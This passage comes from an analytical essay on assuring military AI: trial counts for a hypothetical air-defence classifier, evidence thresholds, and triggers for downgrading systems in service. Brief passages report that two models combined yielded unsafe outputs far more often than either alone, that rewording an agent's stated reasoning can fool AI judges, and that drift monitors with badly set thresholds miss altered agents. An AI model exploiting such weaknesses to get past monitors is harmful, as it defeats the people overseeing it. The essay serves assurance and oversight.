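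The lengths of the nuclear deadlines should not be copied for AI systems. Engineers can estimate how long a plant may run without a pump because they have years of records on similar pumps, and a pump that worked last month will probably work today. A classifier's past performance is a weaker guide because a new type of drone could appear at any time. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave. That makes hazards hard to analyse and limits what testing can achieve. A surveillance test compares a pump's flow with a stated rate, but there may be no equally complete statement of what the classifier should do with every object over the sea.

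Adelard also considers systems that keep learning during operation. Assuring such a system would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which the consultancy thinks is infeasible in most cases. If the system were tested every 92 days, the results could be out of date within hours. Programmes that use nuclear-style tests should therefore freeze the model between tests or test it after every update.

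Military records are also too short to support limits like the ones on engine shutdowns. Airlines accumulate millions of engine hours, and engines fail for reasons that recur across aircraft, while ten batteries might meet a few dozen hostile drones in a year. Enemies, unlike engine failures, can also adapt to the rules. An enemy who learned that unfamiliar decoys push the battery into confirmed engagement might send decoys before a real attack to slow the battery's response. That is a reason to keep the thresholds secret, but not to drop the downgrade, since an enemy who knew that the battery never left autonomous engagement could exploit that too.

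The civil regimes also assume that the system can stop somewhere reasonably safe. A reactor can cool down while other plants supply the grid, an airliner can divert to a clear airport, and an automated car can usually pull over. Stopping has drawbacks even in these cases, as the feedwater calculation shows. The battery may have no safe way to stop during a raid, so its final fallback has to be a smaller role rather than a full shutdown. Between raids, the battery is more like a reactor whose output other plants can replace, and a commander would have much less reason to postpone a suspension or an overdue test.

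## How much evidence should be required before deployment?

Testers can calculate how many trials they need to support a narrow claim about an AI system. To show with 95% confidence that the hypothetical battery's classifier labels at most one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, they need 2,995 independent trials without an error. JSP 936 has no scale for deciding whether one in 1,000 is strict enough. The answer depends on how much harm people will accept from the system, how much they suffer while waiting for it, and who decides. For AI agents, testers often cannot rely on this calculation.

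### A test with no errors allowed

A useful claim has to state what it covers, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advises. The claim here is still about friendly aircraft in daylight. A claim about how often the classifier misses hostile drones is separate and needs its own trials.

Let *p* be the probability that the classifier labels a friendly aircraft hostile, and suppose that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want a classifier that is only just at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so they need:

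(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.001, this gives 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. The documentation for the Python package *reliability* gives the same figure. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a good approximation. If the trials unit can fly 20 friendly aircraft past the battery each day, the test takes 150 days.

The 95% confidence level means that a classifier with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would pass the test about one time in 20. The probability that a classifier that passes is good enough also depends on how good such classifiers usually are, so it need not be 95%.

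A test that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A classifier that makes one error in 2,000, half the permitted rate, passes only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about one in 28,000. Testers can reduce this problem by allowing some errors and running more trials.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
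|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | About 17,000 | 77% | Over 99% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 trials, see one error, and then extend the test to 4,740. This gives a classifier whose true error rate is at the limit a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

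### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the aircraft the battery will meet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knows how to measure the difference between them. Even within one environment, an average can hide worse performance in some conditions. If 300 of the 2,995 flights take place in haze and the classifier makes no errors, the evidence for haze alone supports a limit of only about one in 100.

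Good testing practice can make a sample unrepresentative. The UK Ministry of Defence wants verification data to include cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operational design domain. Difficult cases reveal faults, but a test set full of them doesn't measure how often the classifier will be wrong on an ordinary day. The battery needs a separate set of flights with the normal mix of aircraft, weather and distances.

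Dependence between trials is easier to overlook. A camera that records 100 images during each of 30 flights produces 3,000 images, but they are not independent. If the classifier recognises a helicopter in one image, it will probably recognise it in the next, taken a fraction of a second later. In the worst case the 3,000 images are worth only 30 trials, and a perfect score would support an upper limit of about one in ten on the error rate. Testers should therefore count flights rather than images, and even flights by the same helicopter on the same afternoon may be too alike to count separately.

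The error-rate calculation treats each aircraft as a random draw from the battery's surroundings, but an enemy can choose when and how to attack. An enemy who learned that the classifier confuses helicopters with drones against a low sun could launch drones just as friendly helicopters return at dusk. The yearly average would then be a poor guide to the error rate in that raid. Protection against such attacks needs its own claim, supported by evidence from testers who look for the worst conditions.

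Retraining can make all the trials obsolete. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a failed repair can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A retrained classifier likewise needs to be tested as a new program. If the manufacturer retrains it every three months and a full test takes 150 days, no version will complete the test. Replaying the old images takes minutes, but developers who have seen those images may have tuned the model to them. The owner may not control when the model changes, either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many applications depend on models that outside companies maintain and can update without notice.

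### Very low failure rates

An error limit of one in 1,000 may be far too lax for autonomous engagement. If ten friendly aircraft pass the battery each day, a classifier at that limit will label one of them hostile every 100 days on average, and the battery will fire on it. To keep the chance of such an error in a year to at most 1%, the programme would need a limit of about one in 363,000. A test of that limit with no errors allowed would take almost 1.1 million flights, or about 149 years at 20 flights a day.

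Littlewood and Strigini explain why more sophisticated statistics cannot remove this difficulty. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without a failure is then:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore justify even odds that the system will run for another thousand without failure, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of such testing. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but they need their own support. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want even odds on a million, they must essentially believe before they start that the system can run for a million hours without failure.

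Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns as well. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain are hard to find because they rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

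Butler and Finelli of NASA reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could run a million years' worth of inputs in about 16 months.

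That exception may not suit the battery, because collecting new recordings of real aircraft is slow, even though a computer can classify them very quickly. Simulated images are easy to produce, but the programme would have to show that the classifier responds to them as it does to real ones. JSP 936 calls for care here because an AI system can rely on features of an image that a person would not notice.

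These results rule out demonstrating extreme reliability by testing alone, but testing may still support more modest claims. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. A programme that needs an extreme level of safety should therefore not depend on one component for it, which is another reason to give the battery a second source of identification.

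### What testers can show about AI agents

Testers can agree on what counts as a trial of a classifier because it gives one answer to one image. A trial is harder to define for an agent that assigns batteries to different parts of the coast, because it might consult several databases, write a plan, draw on the previous day's plan and pass some of the work to other agents. In an August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in such agents.

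The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They sorted these by eight dimensions, such as safety, security and robustness, and by three stages of a system's life. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what its users must assume about the system they are testing. They kept an assumption only if a document stated or directly implied it, which left eight assumptions.

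| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It composes its own sequences of actions |
| Specifiable inputs | They know what information the system will receive | It chooses its sources while it runs |
| Fixed connections | The set of tools and platforms it uses is settled before deployment | New tools and agents can join later |
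| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small early differences carry through to later steps |
| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour with no declared change |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was during the test | It sets intermediate goals and can drift from the commander's intent |
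| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents generate one another's inputs |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | It is opaque and can act faster than people can follow |

One of their scenarios shows how sampling can go wrong. An agent proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, which is routine. The other moves the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force advances, which would leave the main force exposed. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both moves in the same class and might test only the harmless one. Thousands of correct transfers of maintenance units would then provide no evidence about the dangerous case.

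Testing components separately can also mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two AI models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment did not involve a military command system, but it shows that two models can pass safety tests separately and still be unsafe together.

The study finds that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". Narrower claims are still possible, and Richard and colleagues set out ten. A programme might show that an agent stays within one defined mission, that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the agent's final answer looks right, or that software checks every high-consequence action against a rule before the action takes effect. It might also show that differences between repeated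 runs stay within a stated range.

The earlier calculation also applies to some of these claims. A programme could require an agent to obey a rule, such as never moving a screening unit without a commander's approval, in at least 999 runs out of 1,000. If each run starts from a known memory and the runs are independent, 2,995 runs without a violation would support that claim for the situations tested. The runs also have to be marked reliably. Testers increasingly use AI models to judge agents' behaviour, but Richard and colleagues report that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

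The study's evidence has limits. Richard and colleagues reviewed public documents, so classified programmes may have better methods, and they chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and ran no experiments. They identified supervisability as a weak assumption but did not assess how to repair it, which is a serious omission for any programme whose fallback is a human operator. Still, the practical advice doesn't depend on every detail. A programme should set a required level for each narrow claim and give the agent only the permissions those claims cover.

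### Four ways to set the level

A fixed numerical limit is the simplest standard to check, because anyone with the trial log can see whether a system has passed. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give safety integrity levels as an example. Each level sets a range for the probability that a safety function fails when needed, from 1–10% at level 1 to 0.001–0.01% at level 4. To show with 95% confidence that a system stays below the upper end of the range, testers need 29 trials without a failure at level 1, 299 at level 2, 2,995 at level 3 and 29,956 at level 4. But the limit is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and one in 1,000 may be strict for a cueing screen but far too lax for a weapon that fires by itself.

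Another standard requires the AI to be at least as good as what it replaces. JSP 936 allows this in some cases and calls it "Globally At Least Equivalent". Its example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. If the battery's operators mislabel one friendly aircraft in 20, testers could show with only 59 error-free trials that the classifier does no worse.

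That saving comes from accepting a poor baseline, which somebody has to measure first. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems are judged against people or older systems that nobody formally certified. Even with the same error rate, the classifier will mislabel ten times as many aircraft as the operators did if it handles ten times as many. "Globally" also suggests that an improvement in one respect may make up for a loss in another, although the ministry does not say so explicitly. A classifier that beat the operators in haze but regularly mistook ambulance helicopters for drones could be equivalent on average and still be unacceptable.

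Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk for military AI, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do. This is a strong objection to making human-level performance the only standard, but a weaker one to making it a minimum, since a classifier that performs worse than the crew it replaces needs some other justification.

A third approach requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A programme must keep reducing a risk until further measures would be out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose the classifier meets its limit, and a cheap radio check would prevent nine in ten of the remaining mistakes. Under ALARP the programme should add the check, even though a fixed limit would let it stop there.

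Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is important for showing that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). He thinks it is possible in at least one meaningful case but impractical in some others, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that only follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. However, ALARP is a poor trigger for a downgrade because what is practicable changes with budgets and technology, and nobody can identify exactly when a system stops meeting the principle.

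Experts use case-by-case judgement where numerical evidence is incomplete. For example, only someone with relevant knowledge can judge whether inland helicopters are similar enough to naval ones to stand in for them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from what people do not know about the system. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, likewise expect some uncertainty to remain whatever methods engineers use, and want assurance to make clear how strong each claim is.

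Small doubts can outweigh an impressive estimate, though. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the classifier's error rate is at most one in 1,000 and can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case the classifier is always wrong if the expert is mistaken, so the chance of an error on the next aircraft could be as high as:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

That is about one in 91, and the doubt contributes ten times as much to it as the estimated error rate does. A supplier's good record also helps less than people expect. Under a simple model that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer with no earlier opinion who sees a development method succeed eight times out of eight should give it only a 90% chance of succeeding next time.

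A fixed limit is the best basis for a downgrade rule because someone other than the risk owner can see when the evidence no longer meets it. The other approaches are most useful for choosing that limit. Equivalence can set the minimum standard, ALARP can require the programme to exceed it, and experts can judge whether the trials resemble the operation.

### The argument that thresholds are weakening

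Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, believe the risk limits for military AI are becoming too lax and that the wrong people are setting them. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr distinguished measuring a risk, which is a technical task, from deciding how much of it to accept, which involves public values. He thought the technologist's role in a democracy ends with the measurement. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power near the risks of everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

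No government or international body has agreed on an equivalent limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify fast adoption. They find this ironic because American engineers developed strict nuclear limits during a real arms race with the Soviet Union.

A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a target that someone else set. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead uses a safety case to set the target, so the people who must meet the standard also produce it. They similarly object that general benchmarks test a model on broad tasks and cannot show that it is fit for a particular military use. Familiar terms such as "safety case" may then lead a duty holder to approve a system that has never met a traditional standard.

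Israel's use of AI in Gaza has been cited as a warning. One algorithm estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by counting mobile phones in the area, so it missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had none. Better phone data could not have corrected this, because the error was in assuming that phones represent people.

Khlaaf and West argue persuasively about who should decide, but their evidence that thresholds have fallen is less complete. They do not track a numerical limit over time or show that a defence ministry lowered one, and in many cases there was no agreed number to lower. They also rely partly on the poor performance of the models available when they wrote, and models have improved greatly since. Their main complaint still applies, because a high score on general tasks does not show how often the battery will fire on a friendly helicopter.

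### The argument that delay costs lives

A strict requirement can also lead to deaths. If the classifier would stop drones that the crew now misses, people on the base may die during the 150 days of trials. JSP 936's foreword presents AI as a way to save lives, for instance by using machines for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. JSP 936 also warns that programmes may needlessly lose the benefits of AI if they cannot accept some incorrect outputs from systems whose overall results are acceptable.

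Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while protection from the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. They also observed that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk if human surgeons often failed at the same task.

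Companies that sell AI argue more forcefully for speed. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns that the United States may fall behind China because its institutions move too slowly. The company would benefit from faster purchases, but its argument may still be right in a particular case, and a programme can examine it with a simple comparison.

Suppose testing takes *m* months, and there is a probability *q* that the system does more harm than good. A good system saves *B* lives a month. A bad one costs *H* lives a month and stays in use for *T* months before somebody withdraws it. If the tests reliably distinguish the two, testing first saves more lives when:

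*q* × *H* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *B* × *m*

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being bad, and testing it first would delay its use by five months. A good system would save one life a month, and a bad one would cause one additional death a month. Testing first would save more lives on average only if a bad system would otherwise stay in use for more than 20 months. If the programme could recognise and withdraw a bad system within six months, immediate use would save more.

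The case for deploying an AI system early depends on being able to suspend it. A commander who wants to skip the trials therefore has to show that somebody will notice a bad system quickly and has the power to remove it. People who argue for speed often treat suspension as another obstacle, which undermines their own case.

The comparison also leaves out a middle course, in which the battery uses the classifier for cueing during the trials while operators identify each aircraft themselves. This would keep some of the classifier's benefit, make *H* smaller, and reduce the loss from delay because the crew would no longer be working without help. JSP 936 already requires a judgement of the balance of risk between AI and existing technology, and says that teams should record the reasons when the risk is major or higher. That record should include the expected loss from delay so that others can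 challenge it.

### Who sets the number, and when

Everybody who might set the required level of evidence has something to gain from where it is set. A program manager who must deliver on time benefits from a low level, as does a supplier, particularly one that also does the testing. Scale AI, for example, promotes its ability both to build AI applications for the Pentagon and to test and evaluate AI models. Having both skills is not improper, but a company should not choose the standard for its own product.

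Testers have an incentive to require more evidence, because people will blame them for an accident after a lenient test but rarely for a death that happened while a good system was still on trial. Commanders may want a low evidence requirement before a campaign and a high one after an accident. Since no official is free of these pressures, it is sensible to divide the work. Testers can estimate the error rate, users can describe the harm caused by delay, and a senior official who is not responsible for the budget or the schedule can set the limit.

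Secrecy makes such a division more important. Khlaaf and West observe that companies conceal how they develop their models and armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can rarely judge whether a limit is reasonable. A programme that can't publish its limit could still show it to an independent reviewer with the necessary clearance.

Before the first flight, the programme should write down the error limit, the number of trials, the grounds for excluding a flight and the number of attempts allowed. After a classifier has made two errors in 2,995 flights, it is easy to find reasons why one of them should not count, and tempting to make a small change and test again. A classifier with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each full test, but if the manufacturer may try five times with new flights, its chance of passing at least once is about 23%.

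A less visible problem is that a programme may choose its limit to fit the tests it can afford. A team with money for only 300 flights may decide to accept one error in 100 because that is the limit 299 perfect trials can support. A team with no test of how its agent behaves in battle may set a pass mark on a general benchmark instead. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* identifies a lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking as the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, so this temptation is probably common.

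When the test budget is small, a programme should reduce the system's role rather than relax the limit on harm. Suppose the programme accepts no more than one mistaken shot per 1,000 friendly aircraft. In confirmed engagement, a mistaken shot requires both a wrong label and an operator who confirms it, so it would be enough to show that the classifier mislabels at most one friendly aircraft in 100 and that the operator confirms at most one wrong label in ten.

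With no errors allowed, that means testing the classifier on 368 flights and the operator on 36 wrong labels. Each test gives 97.5% confidence in its limit, so the programme can be at least 95% confident that both limits hold. The total is 404 trials, compared with 2,995 for autonomous engagement at the same overall limit. The smaller total is valid only if the 36 wrong labels resemble the mistakes the classifier would make. A classifier that passes its 368 flights has made no mistakes to copy, so testers would have to search for conditions that confuse it to find some.

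## How is a shortfall detected in service?

Trials describe a system and its surroundings at the time of the trials, so once the system is in use, something has to prompt people to review the evidence. The prompt can be an indicator that crosses a limit, an expiry date, a change to the system or its surroundings, or a newly found flaw in the assurance argument. A military programme needs all four because error counts, the obvious indicator, work only if somebody can find out afterwards what the system was looking at. That is often impossible in combat, and the evidence can then go out of date without the error count crossing its limit.

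### Four kinds of trigger

An indicator trigger starts from a measurement, such as the number of friendly aircraft that the hypothetical battery's classifier labels hostile each month. The UL 4600 safety standard separates lagging indicators, which count past failures, from leading indicators, which warn of future ones. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. For the battery, a shot at a friendly helicopter is a lagging indicator, while a rise in the number of labels operators reject is a leading one.

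An expiry date needs no measurement, so it still works when nobody has been checking. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from the European standards body ETSI in which assessments start either on a schedule or after a model update, a shift in the data or an anomaly in performance. All of them follow the same steps. The interval between scheduled assessments should depend on how fast the evidence loses its value. If the enemy introduces a new type of drone every four months, a classifier tested yearly could face up to three types it has not been tested on.

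When the programme controls the software, changes to it are easy to detect with a daily version check. UL 4600 also requires teams to record which configuration produced each indicator reading, so that an old version's good record doesn't hide poor early results from a new one. Lee and colleagues warn that an outside company can update a model without notice. A daily test on known images can reveal such a change, but not whether it improved the model. Changes to the surroundings are harder to measure, but many begin with an order. An order to move the battery to a coast where the system has not been tested could itself start the downgrade, before the battery leaves.

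The remaining trigger is a defeater, an objection to the safety argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a report that the classifier mislabels helicopters carrying external fuel tanks. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the test images came from the training flights. The report about fuel tanks suggests a present danger and may justify a restriction the same day. The overlap in the images could lead to a deadline for new tests, and a downgrade if the programme misses it.

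*Defeater Cards* notes that defeaters often emerge during audits and maintenance, and that existing tools for continuous assurance need people to specify their triggers in advance. It proposes records that state what revealed each defeater and what should make people reconsider it. Suppose a reviewer once asked whether sea haze would confuse the classifier, and the team dismissed the question because the battery was inland. If the record said "reconsider near the coast", the order to move there would prompt the team to reopen the question, even if the reviewer had left.

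### Linking a measurement to a claim

A dynamic assurance case is one that people or software update with measurements from service. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define its aim as continued, justified confidence that a system is operating at a level of risk consistent with its approved baseline. Each of their indicators has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of use that the metric covers. For an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, one indicator allows at most one sideways overrun in a million taxi operations.

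Denney and Pai link indicators to a model of how accidents happen as well as to the claims in the safety case. The model includes each barrier against an accident, such as emergency braking, and the probability that it works. When a barrier fails more often than expected, engineers can recalculate the risk of the accident. For the battery, the operator is one of the barriers. If operators began to confirm wrong labels twice as often, the estimated rate of mistaken shots would double, but an indicator that tracked only the classifier would not show the increase because the classifier had not changed.

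*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* turns readings into a level of confidence in a claim. It divides confidence into belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. After *r* satisfactory observations and *s* violations, the shares are:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

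With no observations, uncertainty is 100%. Ten satisfactory observations reduce it to 17% and give 83% belief. If two of the ten are violations, belief falls to 67% and disbelief rises to 17%. The researchers combine each new set of readings with the existing confidence in the claim. Confidence rises gradually with good readings, but a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

The researchers tried this on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. A camera frame counted as a violation if the software missed at least half of the nearby cones, and the calculation used ten frames at a time. Confidence dropped when the software missed cones and recovered slowly afterwards. In a short night-time run, there were too few readings to remove all the uncertainty. The method probably reduces uncertainty too quickly, because it treats successive frames as independent observations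 even though one hidden cone can spoil ten frames in a row.

Neither method determines what happens to the system. *ACCESS* (2024), an engineering method for safety-critical systems, requires software that evaluates an assurance case to report whether the case still holds, but not to take control of the system. This separation prevents a fault in the monitor from disabling the battery, but it also means a report may lead to no action. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) would therefore expand a system's autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a pre-specified action and a person to whom problems are reported.

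The indicators also need checking. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* proposes monitors that detect accidents that happen without warning from any lower-level indicator. If the battery fired on a friendly helicopter while every indicator stayed within its limit, the programme would have to question its choice of indicators as well as its classifier.

### How many errors should trigger a downgrade

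Suppose four batteries in confirmed engagement each see 250 friendly aircraft a month, and a trials unit later establishes what each aircraft was. That gives 1,000 checked identifications a month. If the tolerable rate is one error in 1,000, a classifier exactly at that rate makes one error a month on average, but by chance some months will have none and others three or four.

When errors are rare and independent and the average is *m* a month, the probability of at least four in a month is approximately:

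1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6)

With *m* at 1, the monthly probability of an alarm is about 1.9%. Over 12 months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.019)¹², or about 21%. If the error rate triples, *m* is 3 and the monthly probability rises to about 35%, so the alarm takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.8 months. The same method gives the results for other rules.

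| Rule for acting | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to catch a tripled error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more errors in a month | 63% | 1.7 months |
| Four or more errors in a month | 21% | 2.8 months |
| Five or more errors in a month | 4% | 5.4 months |
| Three or more errors in each of two consecutive months | 6% | 4.7 months |

Waiting for a problem to persist, as the subjective-logic researchers suggest, reduces false alarms but delays detection. If a classifier's error rate triples, it mislabels about eight or nine friendly aircraft before the four-error rule triggers an alarm, and operators have to catch every one. Under the three-error rule, it mislabels about five. There is a 7% chance that the four-error rule will still not have detected the problem after six months.

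A programme can use both limits. Three errors in a month could start an urgent check of the images and some extra test flights, and four could move the classifier to cueing. If the classifier's error rate is at the tolerable rate, the batteries would have about one unnecessary check a year and one unnecessary downgrade every four years or slightly more. If its error rate is half that, the four-error limit has only a 2% chance of causing an unnecessary downgrade in a year.

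Pooling the batteries' records is necessary to reach 1,000 identifications, but it can hide a local problem. If only the coastal battery's error rate triples, the four batteries together average 1.5 errors a month instead of one, and the four-error rule would take about 15 months to trigger. The trials unit should therefore also examine each battery separately and treat a move to new surroundings as a trigger even if the error count has not risen.

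### When nobody knows what the object was

All these calculations assume that the trials unit can establish what each object really was. In peacetime it can compare the classifier's labels with flight plans, radar tracks and transponder signals. In combat, pilots may switch off their transponders to avoid detection. An object that the battery shoots down may sink, and a drone that the classifier labels a bird may fly past without anyone learning of the mistake. A crew that has just fired at something will probably record it as hostile. An operator's agreement with the label doesn't confirm it, because the same haze may have caused both the operator and the classifier to misidentify the object.

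Monitoring is often easier in research than in service. The subjective-logic researchers could count missed cones because their simulator recorded where every cone was. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators without stable ground truth may fall back on proxies such as expert consensus, but in battle the experts may have only the image that confused the classifier.

Partial checking greatly weakens an error count as a way to detect a shortfall. If the trials unit can check only 100 of the 1,000 identifications, a classifier with a tripled error rate will produce an average of 0.3 known errors a month. A trigger set at four errors in a month would take more than 300 years, on average, to detect the increase. Lowering the trigger to a single known error reduces the delay to about 3.9 months but raises the chance of a false alarm in a year to 70%. Both figures are worse than those for the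 three-error rule with full checking.

A programme therefore needs a trigger for the number of checks as well as the number of errors. For example, if the trials unit could not check at least 500 identifications in a month, the programme would treat the evidence as it treats an overdue test. The subjective-logic paper similarly suggests increasing the uncertainty about a claim over time when no fresh evidence arrives. A downgrade could then start when uncertainty exceeded a limit, even if disbelief was still zero.

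A war could push many systems into smaller roles within weeks simply because the checking stopped. Programmes can reduce that risk by creating some ground truth. Headquarters knows where its own helicopters flew, even if the battery did not, and can send the flight records to the trials unit after the mission. Crews can also fly captured or imitation drones past the battery between raids. Friendly flights would show how often the classifier mislabels friendly aircraft but not how often it misses hostile drones, so each claim needs its own source of checks.

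Leading indicators help fill the remaining gap. The trials unit can record how often the classifier returns "unknown", how often its output conflicts with the radar, and how much new images differ from the training images. These figures can change on the first day at the coast, but they can also stay normal while the classifier fails, for instance if it confidently labels every gull a drone. A change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but normal figures do little to justify extending an expiry date.

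### Detecting change in AI agents

Error counts are also hard to use for an agent that plans operations, because there may be no single right answer to compare with its plan. Richard and colleagues collect several techniques for detecting changes in behaviour instead.

Detecting a shortfall starts with measuring how much the agent's behavior normally varies. Testers give the agent the same task many times, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record the steps it takes. They can then tell whether a later difference exceeds the normal variation, which can be large. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which seven had reported effects smaller than the noise between runs. Averages can also be misleading, because an agent may become erratic on one type of task while its overall success rate stays the same.

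Another technique is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when officials approved it, including its starting memory. Testers periodically give the copy a sample of the fielded agent's live inputs and compare the results. If the two produce different plans, the likely cause is what the fielded agent has accumulated in service. The comparison does not show which plan is better, because the fielded agent may have learned something useful. It also misses changes in the world that affect both versions equally. If the enemy adopts a new tactic that neither version accounts for, both may produce the same bad plan.

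Richard and colleagues also describe re-accreditation triggered by behaviour, in which a measured change in the system's behaviour reopens its approval even if nobody has changed the software. They suggest writing such a rule for a class of indicators, so that testers can replace one indicator with a better one without rewriting the rule. Another option, which they take from medical device regulation, is a plan that authorises a limited range of changes in advance. Only changes outside the plan would need a new approval.

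These techniques still need a threshold for action. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures of an agent's consistency into an index from 0 to 1. The index uses the agent's first 20 interactions as a baseline and signals drift when it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. But Rath also calls drift "detectable" below 0.85 and uses a limit of 0.70 to classify cases of drift. All the results come from simulations, so they cannot show which of these thresholds would suit a real agent. The index also mostly measures stability, so an agent that was wrong from the start could score well by staying wrong in the same way.

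A badly set threshold can hide an obvious change in behaviour. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers deliberately altered the behaviour of seven agents. With the threshold at 0.126, the monitor issued only a mild warning about one of them. After the threshold was recalibrated to about 0.052, it issued its most serious warning about the same agent.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the right trigger level remains unresolved. A programme can still set a provisional level just outside the measured range of normal variation and respond in a small way when it is crossed, such as by requiring an officer to approve each plan while testers investigate. For changes that could kill people, such as leaving the main force unscreened, one confirmed case should be enough to trigger a response, however stable the agent is on average.

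### Baselines that absorb slow decline

Some monitors update their baseline for normal behaviour as they run. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, tested one that compares recent scores with a moving average. In simulations of agents drifting from their goals, it reduced the average detection time from 12.3 seconds with fixed limits to 5.6 seconds, and the false-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.9%. Adaptive monitors suit sudden changes because they can filter out harmless variation from week to week.

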